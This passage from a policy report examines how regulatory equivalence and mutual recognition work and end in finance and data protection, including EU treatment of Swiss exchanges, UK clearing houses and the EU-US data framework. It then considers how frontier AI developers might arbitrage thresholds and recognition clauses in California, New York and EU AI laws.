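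On this account, a stricter approach after Brexit was predictable, because the EU's main financial centre was now outside the bloc and the UK, the strongest advocate of openness, had lost its vote. James and Quaglia thought that the EU's treatment of Switzerland might partly have been a tactical move in the Brexit negotiations. The think tank foraus made the same point more bluntly, arguing that the UK could have demanded any favour that Switzerland received. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but no Commission document confirms it.

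Those who see equivalence as a bargaining tool point to cases where the host found nothing wrong with the foreign rules and still refused to recognise them. Benjamin Leisinger, a Swiss lawyer whom Watson interviewed, said the EU had used equivalence as a "bargaining chip". Defenders of discretion argue that the host is exposed if a foreign supervisor fails. Pennesi's description of the UK as "super-systemic" in the EU's eyes fits this argument, because a failure in London would do much more damage than one in a small, distant market.

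The clearest disagreement is over whether foreign policy can be evidence of risk. The Commission argues that it can, and for some subjects this is persuasive. A government that tolerates money laundering probably also supervises its banks badly. It is much harder to see how a dispute over wage protection could be evidence of risk at a stock exchange.

The Swiss case fits the bargaining view much better, though there is a stronger argument for linking equivalence to the framework treaty. The treaty would have created a way for Swiss law to follow changes in EU law, so signing it might have shown that Switzerland would stay aligned. But the treaty applied to the existing bilateral agreements, and stock-exchange equivalence does not rest on any of them. The Commission also demanded no such mechanism from the US, Hong Kong or Australia.

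The Commission had stronger grounds for caution in the UK case. The UK's rules matched the EU's when it left, but they might not stay similar. British ministers had presented the freedom to diverge as a benefit of leaving, and the Commission wanted to know how far they would go. The risk was also larger than with any other country, because so much of the EU's own financial business ran through London.

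Caution does not fully explain the EU's refusal, however. The EU could have recognised British rules and withdrawn recognition if the UK later weakened them, which is how the system normally deals with change. Refusing also benefited the EU, because several trading firms set up offices there after Brexit to keep their access, bringing jobs and tax revenue. A host state that gains business by refusing recognition will find it easier to conclude that the risks are too high, even if its concerns are sincere.

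The American clearing-house case was only partly political, because the two sides were clearly bargaining, but over financial safeguards that American clearing houses could adopt. Switzerland, by contrast, could not have met the EU's condition by improving its exchanges. When the EU later planned closer supervision of American clearing houses, mainly because of Brexit, leading American and European regulators argued publicly. Both sides had important markets to protect, which kept the argument on financial regulation.

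### What invites politics

The Swiss outcome was possible because one side could decide alone. Switzerland could not demand a renewal, even though it had a published finding in its favour. Under a treaty like the one between the UK and Switzerland, a government must go through an agreed process before it stops recognising the other's rules.

Short time limits make it easier for the Commission to use its discretion. To end a decision with no expiry date, it would have had to propose a repeal, give reasons and normally win the support of a committee of member states. The Swiss decision had an end date, so the Commission could let it lapse without explaining in a legal text why Swiss exchanges were no longer equivalent. The time limits also gave the EU two deadlines to use in the treaty talks, December 2018 and June 2019. A time limit makes sense when rules are new or changing quickly, but the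 Commission had not identified any such problem in Switzerland.

A host can use recognition as leverage in an unrelated negotiation. If the EU recognised California's oversight of frontier models for a year at a time, any renewal could fall during a trade dispute between Brussels and Washington. California's regulators could not settle that dispute, just as FINMA could not settle an argument about free movement. Recognition by an expert agency with no role in trade policy would carry less of this risk.

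The fourth condition is one-sided dependence. Across the Swiss and British cases, the EU withheld recognition where foreign firms needed its customers and granted it where its own banks needed foreign infrastructure. Dependence can change quickly. The EU had considerable power over the Swiss exchanges until 1 July 2019, when Switzerland found a way for European firms to keep trading in Zurich without the EU's approval.

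## How does recognition end, and who bears the cost?

A host state can repeal a recognition decision or, if the decision has an end date, let it lapse, as the EU did with the Swiss exchanges. A court can also annul a decision that the government wanted to keep. The damage depends mostly on whether the firms relying on the decision have another way to carry on.

### Repeal: credit ratings from five countries

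Credit rating agencies publish opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, EU banks and insurers may use a rating for certain regulatory purposes only if it comes through one of three routes. The agency can register in the EU, or a foreign agency can seek certification under an equivalence decision for its home country. The third route is endorsement, in which a foreign agency sets up a unit in the EU that vouches for ratings produced elsewhere, as Bloomberg's *EU to Strip Five Countries of Some Market Access Rights, FT Says* explains.

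In 2012 the European Commission found the rules of nine jurisdictions equivalent to the EU's. The EU tightened its own rules in 2013, and from 1 June 2018 the Commission had to judge foreign rules against the stricter version. Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States kept their status. On 29 July 2019 the Commission repealed its decisions on Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore, which was the first time it had withdrawn equivalence from any country.

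Australia lost its status even though it had not weakened its rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1276* (2019) acknowledged that Australia still met the three original conditions but found that it fell short on those added later. Australian law did not stop an agency from rating a company that owned more than 10% of it, and agencies could change their methods without first consulting the market. The Commission accepted some differences and judged Australia's protection of confidential information credible. But it compared the two sets of rules and offered no evidence that Australian ratings had been less reliable. Its assessment was less outcomes-based than its work on American clearing houses.

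The five countries could have changed their laws, but according to the European Commission, they decided not to because the activity was small in scale.

The five governments had plenty of notice. The stricter test took effect five years after the EU published the new rules, and the repeal came fourteen months after that. ESMA reported in November 2017 that Australia's rules were insufficient. The Commission then told the governments what it intended, invited them to respond, and opened the draft decisions to public comment for four weeks. The Australian repeal took effect on 19 August 2019, twenty days after publication.

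The repeals seem to have harmed hardly anyone. A&O Shearman names certified agencies from only Mexico, the United States and Japan, so agencies in the five countries were apparently not using the decisions. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Ratings issued by credit rating agencies in Singapore* (2019) reports the Singapore regulator's statement that the country's agencies already reached the EU through endorsement and would continue to do so. Pennesi overstates the effect of the repeals by citing them as an example of foreign firms suddenly losing their EU clients.

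The repeals mattered more as a signal. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a Commission vice-president, called them "some kind of a precedent for monitoring adherence", as quoted in MercoPress' *EU warns Argentina and Brazil on credit agencies ratings regulations* (2019). Michael Huertas, a lawyer Watson interviewed, thought they might partly be a warning to the UK. But the EU had set the 2018 date three years before the Brexit referendum, so Brexit may better explain why the repeals were publicised than why they happened.

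### Expiry: euro clearing in London

In an interest-rate swap, two parties exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones, usually to protect themselves against rate changes. A single British clearing house, LCH in London, handles more than 90% of the centrally cleared euro interest-rate derivatives that firms trade outside exchanges. That figure comes from the European Commission's current equivalence decision for British clearing houses, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/215* (2025).

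Without such a decision, EU banks could not have kept using LCH normally after Brexit. The Commission has adopted three since 2020, each with an end date:

| Adopted | Time left before access would have ended | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September 2020 | About 3 months | 30 June 2022 |
| 8 February 2022 | Under 5 months | 30 June 2025 |
| 30 January 2025 | 5 months | 30 June 2028 |

The EU extended recognition each time because it was not ready to do without British clearing houses. In 2021 a working group of EU authorities studied how to move clearing into the EU, and the Commission concluded that June 2022 was too soon. When the Commission extended recognition again in 2025, the financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, said the aim was "avoiding short-term risks" while reducing reliance on British clearing houses, according to EU Reporter (2025). The industry had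 asked for a decision with no time limit, PostTrade 360 (2025) reported.

The EU's dependence on UK clearing houses also seems to have made the Commission's assessment more lenient. The Commission noted that the UK had suspended, for at least three years, key parts of the system for recognising foreign clearing houses that EU law requires. It also said that the Bank of England's wide power to withdraw temporary recognition created legal uncertainty, but it still treated the condition as fulfilled "at this point in time". Switzerland lost its recognition even though the Commission had found, without such a reservation, that it met every condition.

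The EU worries about relying on British clearing houses even if British supervision is sound. ESMA's *First Annual Report of the Joint Monitoring Mechanism* (2026) explains that in a crisis a British clearing house could demand more margin from EU banks or accept less of their collateral, just when they were short of cash. If the clearing house were failing, British authorities might not put EU financial stability first. The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that looks for threats to the whole financial system, says a clearing house has "lock-in power" when its customers have no workable alternative.

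For years the Commission urged banks to cut their exposure voluntarily. A law that took effect in December 2024 now requires EU firms with enough business in the relevant euro and Polish zloty derivatives to keep an active account at an EU clearing house and to test each year that it could handle a rapid transfer of positions from abroad. Firms with more than €6 billion of this business must also clear a representative number of trades there. Under an earlier reform, the EU can, as a last resort, require a systemically important foreign clearing house to serve EU firms from an entity inside the EU.

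The first results are modest, as the EU has built up an alternative to London without much reducing its exposure. ESMA's *Preliminary Assessment of the Effectiveness of the Active Account Requirement* (2026) found that about 500 firms had notified regulators that the rule applied to them. London's share of the initial margin that EU clearing members post fell from 58% in late 2024 to 51% a year later. ESMA attributes this mainly to higher margin at EU clearing houses, with little decline in London. If margin in London had stayed the same, margin in the EU would have had to rise by about a third to produce that change.

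Smaller firms moved the most, and some moved everything, while the largest banks kept substantial business in London. British clearing houses still handled over 90% of volumes in some products. These figures stop at the end of 2025, and the shift may have sped up since. Jakubowski (2026), in *EU clearing shift accelerates under EMIR 3.0, BNP Paribas says*, reported in November that the French bank had seen a significant move to EU clearing houses. ESMA's full assessment is due in 2027, a year before recognition expires.

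Since recognition has never lapsed, the only costs so far have come from preparing for that possibility. EU firms have paid for second accounts, annual tests and regular reports. An expiry would cost them far more, because splitting a portfolio between two clearing houses reduces the offsetting that keeps margin low. Suppose a bank has one set of swaps that needs €100 million of margin on its own and an opposite set that needs €80 million. In one clearing house, the combined margin might be around €20 million. If the bank had to move the smaller set to the EU and left the other in London, it would need €180 million. Moving both sets would avoid this, but only if enough other traders moved too.

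### Annulment: personal data sent to the United States

EU law generally restricts the export of personal data outside the bloc. The Commission can lift the restriction for a country by finding its protection "adequate", which under EU case law means essentially equivalent to the EU's own. An adequacy decision therefore closely resembles an equivalence decision in finance, but it involves a fundamental right, and people can challenge it in court on that ground.

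The Commission first accepted American data protection in 2000, under the Safe Harbor arrangement. The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) summarises the judgments as finding that American surveillance did not meet EU standards for privacy and for people's ability to seek redress. The companies that relied on these arrangements could do nothing about either problem.

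Companies had known about the lawsuits but could not know when or how the Court would rule. In 2020 the Court also declined to keep Privacy Shield in force for a transitional period, reasoning that annulment would not leave a legal vacuum because EU data law already allowed certain necessary transfers. For other transfers, companies could switch to standard contractual clauses (pre-approved terms that bind the foreign recipient) or to approved rules within a corporate group. Data flows therefore did not stop altogether, but the law firm BCLP recalls a period of challenges and uncertainty for transfers. Companies on both sides of the Atlantic bore the cost, and the EU and the United States took three years to replace Privacy Shield. Annulment also could not bring back data that companies had already sent.

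In September 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to the replacement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, brought by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament (Clifford Chance, 2025). Latombe appealed the following month (Court of Justice of the EU, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). He disputes that the American body that hears complaints about surveillance is independent and that the safeguards on bulk data collection are sufficient. The appeal was still pending in November 2026.

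On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises companies make under the framework, and EU law requires data protection oversight to be independent. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and calls for an orderly withdrawal. The group's honorary chair is Max Schrems, whose lawsuits ended the two earlier arrangements.

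The EU's data protection authorities asked the Commission in July to review the framework. EU and US officials said at a conference in November that it remained sound, according to Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. The American official argued that the FTC could still enforce the rules. The Commission's representative said the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data or the other transfer tools.

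The officials have a point, since the Court objected to surveillance in 2015 and 2020, and the FTC does not oversee surveillance. But noyb points out that the complaints body rests on an executive order, which a president can change at any time. Both sides have a stake in the argument. Almost eight months before the ruling, *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) called the framework vulnerable to political shifts in Washington.

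More than 3,700 organisations now take part in the framework. If the Court annuls it, they could lose it on the day of the judgment. The Commission could give them time to switch if it withdrew the framework first.

### Why recognition decays

A recognition decision compares two regimes at one moment, as Pennesi points out, and both keep changing afterwards. The host changed its rules in the credit ratings case, while in the personal data case the home state's institutions changed after a court had upheld the decision. The text of the decision stayed the same in both cases, so nobody would have noticed the gap without checking.

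Pennesi writes that before Brexit the Commission did not check its recognition decisions systematically and relied on regular talks with its main partners. The Commission now separates continuous monitoring from formal review, which tests a decision against every criterion again. A foreign authority can trigger a review just by being slow to share information. The Commission argues that monitoring makes recognition more stable because it catches problems while the foreign government can still fix them. Without monitoring, a litigant may be the first to find a problem.

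AI laws may drift apart faster than financial rules. A host that had assessed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 would have recognised a law that covered distilled models, but amendments removed that coverage three months later. California's annual review of its definitions could lead to similar changes.

Monitoring helps only if the host can act on what it finds. The EU could repeal its credit-rating decisions because users had another way to rely on foreign ratings. Its threat to end recognition of British clearing houses has been weak because users lack such an alternative, and bankers and supervisors in London can see that. Fixed end dates did not strengthen the threat, since the Commission extended them whenever they came close. The threat will become more credible only if EU clearing houses can take on the business.

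Courts can end recognition even when both governments want to keep it, as the Court of Justice did with two data arrangements. Dependence did not prevent the judgments, but it probably explains why the Commission negotiated a replacement each time.

### How much notice is enough?

When the Commission withdraws recognition, it can set a transition period, and it can restore recognition later if the country meets the conditions again. The right length for the transition depends on how long users need to move. Twenty days was enough for credit ratings because nobody had to move. The 60 days' notice in the SEC's arrangement with Australia was harmless while no firm was using the arrangement. For euro clearing, the EU will have allowed seven and a half years between the end of the Brexit transition and June 2028, and that may still be too short.

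For frontier AI, the host's position would seem easier in theory. If the EU stopped recognising California's oversight, a developer could still sell its model in Europe, but it would have to meet the EU's duties directly. The developer would need time to prepare the documents, and European customers would suffer only if it delayed or withdrew a model. Withdrawing an open-weight model would not affect copies already downloaded.

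Ending recognition might cause the regulator more trouble than the developer. After years of relying on California, the AI Office would have to examine the models itself, with a small evaluation staff that had lost practice. The active account requirement suggests a safeguard. A host could keep examining a representative share of the models while it recognised the home state's oversight, so that it could take over the rest if it had to.

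## How do firms exploit differences between jurisdictions?

If two regimes differ, a firm can practise regulatory arbitrage, arranging its business so that the lighter regime applies, for example by choosing where to book a trade, hold a liability or open an office. American banks did this with swaps by changing their contracts so that a legal definition no longer covered their foreign affiliates. Critics say life insurers do it by moving liabilities to Bermuda, whose rules both the EU and the United States recognise. Regulators can close a gap in a definition by rewording it, but rewording does little to stop arbitrage once a host state has agreed to accept another state's rules.

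### How banks took swaps outside the American rules

The US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after swaps helped bring down several large financial firms. The act requires dealers to trade the most common swaps on electronic platforms called swap execution facilities, where clients can compare prices from several dealers. Its swaps rules apply abroad only to activity with a "direct and significant" connection to American commerce, so the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had to decide which foreign affiliates of American banks to cover.

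The CFTC's 2013 guidance covered foreign affiliates whose American parents guaranteed their swaps, and at the time parents guaranteed virtually all of them. *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015), a Reuters investigation, reported that the banks then removed the guarantees, relying on a footnote under which only explicit promises of support counted. One derivatives lawyer estimated that by mid-2014 the five largest American banks had changed hundreds of thousands of contracts. Their London affiliates then fell largely outside the American rules, and Europe did not adopt its own platform-trading rule until 2018.

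Clients could no longer claim against the American parent if its London affiliate failed, but investors told Levinson that prices barely changed. JP Morgan told one hedge fund to sign the new contract or find another bank, according to the fund's lawyer. The American banks' monthly trading of euro interest-rate swaps with other dealers fell from more than $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014. The banks were trading as much as ever, but their London affiliates were now classed as European in the data.

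### Did the rules cause the move?

*Centralized Trading, Transparency and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity* (Benos, Payne and Vasios, 2018) analyses more than 600,000 reports of swap trades from January 2013 to September 2014. The reports from LCH identify the parties and their locations. After new trading platforms opened in October 2013, trades between American and non-American parties fell from about 20% of euro swap volume to 5%. The CFTC made the platforms compulsory for US persons in February 2014.

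The economists confirmed the drop in a regression that controlled for other market conditions. They then looked at groups that had less reason, or less ability, to avoid the platforms:

| Group | Change after the platforms opened | Explanation this weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar swaps | No similar fall in trades between American and non-American parties | A general retreat from cross-border trading |
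| Euro swaps involving a client | No similar fall | Clients avoiding the platforms |
| Dealers that already traded mainly from Europe | Almost no change in trading between dealers | European dealers taking business from American ones |

Banks with desks in several countries accounted for the shift by moving trades between their own desks. Their desks outside the United States handled 75% of their euro trades with other dealers before the platforms opened and 95% afterwards.

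This evidence is good but weaker than the evidence for the paper's main result, that the platforms made dollar swaps cheaper to trade. For that result, the economists compared dollar swaps with euro swaps before and after the rule, which removes any change common to both. For the migration, they had only trends over time and the comparisons above, so another event in late 2013 that affected American dealers' euro business could have produced the same pattern. They call the pattern "not direct proof" of avoidance. According to Berkovitz (2020), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on the Final Rule*, the trading firm Citadel linked the shift to a different decision, by CFTC staff, to suspend American rules for swaps that US-based employees arranged between foreign parties.

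The banks' motives are also in dispute. Benos and his co-authors suspect that dealers wanted to control who could trade with them, because the platforms let in competitors. Customers gained from the platforms, as trading costs for users of dollar swaps fell by an estimated $3 million to $6 million a day relative to euro swaps. Bank executives told Levinson that European platforms had refused to admit American banks for fear of coming under the CFTC. Both explanations are consistent with the shift, which was confined to trades between dealers. The industry group ISDA argued in *Summer Reading* (2015) that foreign clients often preferred a local counterparty, and that the trades were still subject to local rules. Client preference fits the data less well, because trades involving clients did not move.

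Gandré, Mariathasan and colleagues (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Global Derivatives Market Reform*, found a similar pattern over a longer period. They followed the interest-rate swaps held by foreign subsidiaries of the five largest American dealers from 2010 to 2019, and scored 18 countries and the EU on how far they had carried out the same reforms. The dealers moved swaps towards the countries that had reformed less. Countries that delayed reform to attract the dealers could have skewed this result, so the economists also predicted each country's pace of reform from features that predated it, such as whether its central bank was a regulator.

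They conclude that American banks shifted up to 60% of their activity abroad. The 60% figure matches the shift at Citigroup, which held almost all its swaps in the United States in 2010. These figures use gross face values, which count offsetting positions separately and so overstate the risk that moved. The share held abroad fell slightly between 2015 and 2019 as other countries caught up with the American rules.

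### How the CFTC responded

In 2016 the CFTC tried a different test in its margin rule for swaps that do not go through a clearing house. According to the CFTC, a subsidiary could not use a limited exclusion for foreign dealers if its accounts were consolidated with those of an American parent. This test was much harder to avoid, because a bank can delete a guarantee from a contract but usually cannot take a subsidiary out of its accounts without giving up control of it. The test covered only margin, so affiliates without a guarantee stayed outside the rules on clearing, platform trading and reporting, as Risk.net explained in *Double standards* when the CFTC proposed the change.

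The CFTC's 2013 guidance looked at the substance of an arrangement when deciding whether it was a guarantee, including whether it moved risk back to the United States. The guidance also covered "affiliate conduits". For example, a London affiliate might agree a swap with a German bank and then an identical one with its New York parent, which leaves the risk in New York and the German bank's contract in London. In 2020 the CFTC narrowed its general definition of a guarantee to arrangements that give the other party a legal claim on the guarantor, and it dropped the conduit provision.

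The CFTC defended the new definition as more workable because it matched the one in the margin rule and spared firms a separate assessment. Berkovitz replied that a bank unable to tell whether it guaranteed its own affiliates should not be a global bank. He reported that several American banks booked more than 10% of their swaps with other banks through foreign subsidiaries, and some booked close to half. But the banks had avoided the rules under the broader 2013 definition, which suggests that a definition based on substance also needs a regulator willing to enforce it.

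### Life insurance liabilities in Bermuda

In asset-intensive reinsurance, an insurer passes a set of annuities or savings policies to a reinsurer, usually along with the benefit of the investments that back them. The original insurer still has to pay its customers if the reinsurer fails. The *Issues Paper on structural shifts in the life insurance sector* (2025), from the IAIS, the international body of insurance supervisors, describes how countries differ in the reserves and capital they require for these policies and the investments they allow to back them.

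Suppose an insurer's home rules require it to hold $110 million of assets against a set of annuities, while a reinsurer abroad needs only $103 million for the same policies. Reinsuring the annuities abroad frees $7 million for the two firms to share. Customers are owed as much as before, but fewer assets back their annuities. The lower requirement may be justified if the reinsurer spreads its risks better. But if an insurer reinsures with a company in its own group, and no risk leaves the group, the IAIS warns that the difference in rules may be the main reason for the deal.

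American life insurers had passed more than $2 trillion of reserves to reinsurers by 2023, over four times the 2017 amount, according to *The transformation of the life insurance industry* (Aquilina, Garavito and colleagues, 2025). The share held by offshore centres, such as the Cayman Islands, rose from 15% to 40%, which implies that the offshore amount grew more than tenfold in six years, to about $800 billion.

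The Royal Gazette reports that Bermuda's insurance rules have had full equivalence under Solvency II, the EU's insurance solvency law, since 2016. EU supervisors must therefore treat a Bermudian reinsurer much like a European one, and this recognition is part of what makes the transaction worthwhile. The banks' swaps affiliates, by contrast, had escaped the American rules without any finding that British rules were comparable, so the CFTC could not have stopped them by withholding recognition.

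Insurers also choose which policies to send abroad, and they have a reason to send the ones that face looser rules there. So even if the two regimes are equivalent overall, the policies that move could lose some protection.

The International Monetary Fund has said that offshore insurers set up by private equity firms use regulatory arbitrage and are less transparent than onshore ones. It named Bermuda, according to The Royal Gazette's *Authorities respond to IMF concern over Bermuda life reinsurers*. Supervisors also worry that if a reinsurance deal ends early, the original insurer may get back investments that are hard to sell or that its home rules do not fully count. The IAIS considers the risk to global financial stability relatively small for now, but growing.

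Bermuda's regulator disputes that its market is a weak point. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Insights and Reflections on Asset Intensive Reinsurance in Bermuda* (2025) puts the island's share of the world's life insurance provisions, through asset-intensive reinsurance, at 1.8%. Bolivar (2026), in *BILTIR signals continued scrutiny of Bermuda life reinsurance asset strategies*, puts the whole Bermudian life reinsurance market at $1.52 trillion. If that were 1.8% of the world's life provisions, the total would be about $84 trillion, more than twice the assets of the insurance sector in the 29 jurisdictions that Aquilina and colleagues cite. The regulator's figure must therefore cover only part of the Bermudian market.

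In a severe stress test, the median Bermudian life insurer had liquid assets worth 471% of its needs in 2024, against a minimum of 105%, according to Insurance Business' *US Treasury joins scrutiny of $1.52 trillion Bermuda reinsurance market*. This suggests that the typical insurer could meet a sudden demand for cash, but it does not show whether reserves are large enough to pay annuities over thirty years. Bermuda tightened its disclosure rules from January 2026, and fewer new life reinsurers arrived in 2025, as Insurance Business' *Bermuda life insurers' liquidity ratios soar past regulatory minimum* reports.

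The EU's exposure is smaller than America's. European insurers send nearly 28% of the risk they reinsure outside the European Economic Area, and 26.5% of that share goes to Bermuda, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *EIOPA flags financial stability risks related to private credit*. Bermuda therefore receives about 7% of everything they reinsure, including non-life business. Petra Hielkema, who chairs EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, said in April 2026 that Bermuda's regulator was willing to explain what it saw in the market. At the same event, the Bermudian regulator's chief executive, Craig Swan, called his agency "one of the most monitored regulators on the planet", as quoted in Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *BMA's 'happy marriage' with EIOPA highlights Bermuda's global regulatory standing* (2026).

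Recognition limits what European supervisors can do. EIOPA's *Supervisory Statement on the supervision of third-country reinsurance* (2024) focuses on reinsurers from countries without equivalence, although parts of it also apply to reinsurers from equivalent countries. In it, EIOPA reminds national supervisors to show "due respect" for equivalence decisions, according to William Fry's *EIOPA publishes Supervisory Statement on reinsurance from third country reinsurers*.

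American state regulators acted without withdrawing recognition. In 2025 they adopted a guideline that requires insurers to test whether the assets behind certain reinsured policies will cover the payments due, as Mayer Brown's *The Globalization of Asset Intensive Reinsurance* (2026) explains. The guideline applies to the American insurer, so regulators need no power over the reinsurer in Bermuda.

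### Minimal offices after Brexit

British firms faced a different problem, because the EU mostly refused to recognise their home rules. To keep serving EU customers, many obtained a licence in one member state, which is valid across the bloc. The cheapest way was to open a small office there and leave the traders and risk managers in London.

ESMA told national authorities in 2017 not to license "letter-box" entities that delegated nearly all their work abroad. The EU feared that member states would compete for relocating firms by setting weak requirements.

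Banks could also keep the risk in London. The new EU entity would trade with a European client and then make an identical trade with its London affiliate, much like the conduits that worried Berkovitz. The European Central Bank reviewed the trading desks of relocated banks in 2022 and found that about 70% of the desks used this kind of arrangement. It judged that about a fifth of the desks needed supervisory action, and it pressed those banks to keep more staff and risk management in the EU.

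The firms had complied with the licensing rule, but its drafters had assumed that a licensed firm would have people who could run it. Supervisors responded by requiring firms to have real operations as well as a legal entity.

### Frontier models: thresholds and affiliates

A developer could copy the banks by arranging its training so that no legal definition covers the result. It could stop just below 10^26 FLOP, or use methods that the compute count leaves out, such as distillation. There is no public evidence that any developer had done this to avoid a law by December 2026, so this remains a prediction. Such evidence would be hard to find, because many developers do not publish their compute and a company may have ordinary commercial reasons to train a smaller model. The largest developers also have little to gain, since their compliance costs are low compared with the cost of a frontier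 training run.

The EU has the strongest defences against this strategy because its counting rules are wider and it has the power to designate models. Closing a new gap in the US states would normally require legislation.

The state laws are harder to avoid by splitting up a company, because their revenue test counts affiliates. California's definition of an affiliate is based on control, much like the accounting test in the CFTC's margin rule, so a technology company could not avoid the duties by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. No company is known to have tried this.

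The clause covers companies under common control but not investors or partners. If a cloud company with $200 billion in revenue took a 30% stake in a laboratory and supplied its chips, the laboratory's own revenue would probably still decide its status, unless the arrangement amounted to control. Guarantees gave London affiliates similar financial support while they remained separate from the parent company.

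The second weakness is that California adds up affiliates' revenue but does not clearly add up their compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and a sister company continues training it with another 6 × 10^25. The model exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but neither company reaches it alone. A court might treat them as one developer, though this is not explicit in the text. Splitting the training this way would not avoid the EU threshold, because each half exceeds 10^25.

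### Withholding a model from one region

Developers have already withheld models from the EU. In 2024 Meta, which had blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, released image-reading versions of its open-weight Llama 3.2 under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the bloc. The main dispute at the time concerned the use of Europeans' personal data for training, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply. The case is therefore evidence that companies will withhold a model because of regulation, but not that the systemic-risk tier leads them to do so.

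Withholding a model from a region differs from moving a swap to London, because the developer gives up at least some customers. It looks more like arbitrage if the model reaches the region anyway. Meta's licence, for example, let Europeans use products that others had built with the withheld models. The AI Act partly closes this route, because its duties can apply to companies that build an excluded model into products sold in the EU. But those duties do little to stop someone outside the EU from using the model to attack a European target.

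### Choosing a lighter home

The United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* predicts that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may move their work to places with fewer rules, but it gives no example of a company that has done so. To move its work, a frontier laboratory would have to relocate researchers and find enough chips and electricity, whereas banks could move swaps by changing a contract. The laboratory could move its legal headquarters more easily.

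Moving would also achieve little under current law. A developer that left San Francisco for a country without AI rules would still have duties under EU and New York law if it sold its models in those markets. It might escape some of its California duties for models it trained but never released.

Firms are also less able to play EU regulators off against each other than they were after Brexit, because the Commission supervises general-purpose models centrally. However, the AI Act and the Korean law require a local representative only to deal with the authorities and hold documents. Neither law requires engineers or safety staff in the region, so a company could comply with the kind of minimal office that EU financial supervisors rejected.

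Mutual recognition would make a developer's choice of home state matter more. If the EU relied on a home state's oversight, a developer could change the rules it faced in Europe by moving to that state, as an insurer can change the rules it faces by moving annuities to Bermuda. The United Nations University article recommends mutual recognition of core safety standards to remedy arbitrage. That would work if the standards were close and both sides enforced them, but otherwise it could encourage arbitrage. A host state could limit this risk by recognising only developers whose research and safety teams were mainly in the home state.

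### Arbitrage or fragmentation

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) argue that states behave as strategically as companies. Governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to promote national interests, while companies respond to differences between these rules and sometimes try to capture them. If every state applies its own rules to everyone, firms gain less by moving but face many conflicting regimes. Deference between states reduces this duplication but gives firms more opportunities for arbitrage.

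The three scholars think this may push countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules. But they expect high stakes and conflicting interests to work against harmonisation and pull states towards isolation. They draw on the history of competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing.

Finance provides evidence of the trade-off. When the CFTC's rules applied to American banks abroad, European platforms excluded the banks, according to the executives Levinson interviewed. When the banks avoided the rules, the trades continued without the protections Congress had wanted.

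The evidence of regulatory capture is suggestive. Levinson counted more than 300 meetings between the five largest banks and the CFTC while it was writing its rules. Of the 50 CFTC staff members who met those banks at least ten times, at least 25 later worked for large swaps dealers or their lawyers and lobbyists. These contacts gave the banks an opportunity for influence, but regulators also have to meet the firms they are about to regulate.

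Finance offers less support for the idea that states compete by weakening their rules. Gandré and colleagues found that the pace of derivatives reform depended mostly on a country's existing institutions and on how badly the financial crisis hurt it. Bermuda has a stronger interest in keeping its market attractive because its insurance sector is more than 150 times the size of its economy. But it also needs the EU and the United States to keep recognising its rules.

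A club could also create a new gap if its members defined frontier models differently. Suppose the EU agreed to rely on California's oversight of every developer based there. A Californian company could then train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and sell it in Europe with no frontier duties, because California's law would not cover the model and the EU would have waived its own rules. The EU could prevent this by recognising California's oversight only for models on which California imposes duties.

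## What recognition clauses do AI laws already contain?

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois each have a recognition clause that lets a developer meet some state duties by following a federal rule the state has accepted. These clauses do not cover foreign law. An Illinois bill would have accepted a commitment to the EU's Code of Practice, but it never left committee. The EU and South Korea have provisions that resemble recognition, though these mostly concern other kinds of AI.

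### How following a federal rule becomes state compliance

California's clause, which Counsel Stack reproduces, works in four steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal text must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require any report to California.
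2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the office.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's incident-reporting rules, to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it has violated California's law.

The developer can withdraw its declaration and go back to California's own rules.

Because the clause covers guidance documents, it can turn voluntary federal advice into a binding duty. For example, a federal agency might recommend that developers report serious incidents within five days. If California designates the recommendation and a developer declares that it will follow that guidance, a report on the eighth day breaks California law, even though the state's own deadline is 15 days. A large developer would also risk a civil penalty. A developer might still accept the tighter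 deadline to avoid running two procedures.

The closest model in finance to California's clause is substituted compliance. An EU equivalence decision leaves the foreign supervisor to enforce the foreign rules, whereas California's attorney general could sue over a breach of the federal standard even if federal officials did nothing. This partly addresses Verdier's concern that a partner will supervise its firms lightly once it has won recognition. But the attorney general would first have to learn of the breach, and the clause doesn't guarantee that California sees the federal reports.

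New York's clause closely follows California's but fixes this weakness. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer that uses a federal standard to send the state a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to the federal authorities.

### Incident reports or the whole law

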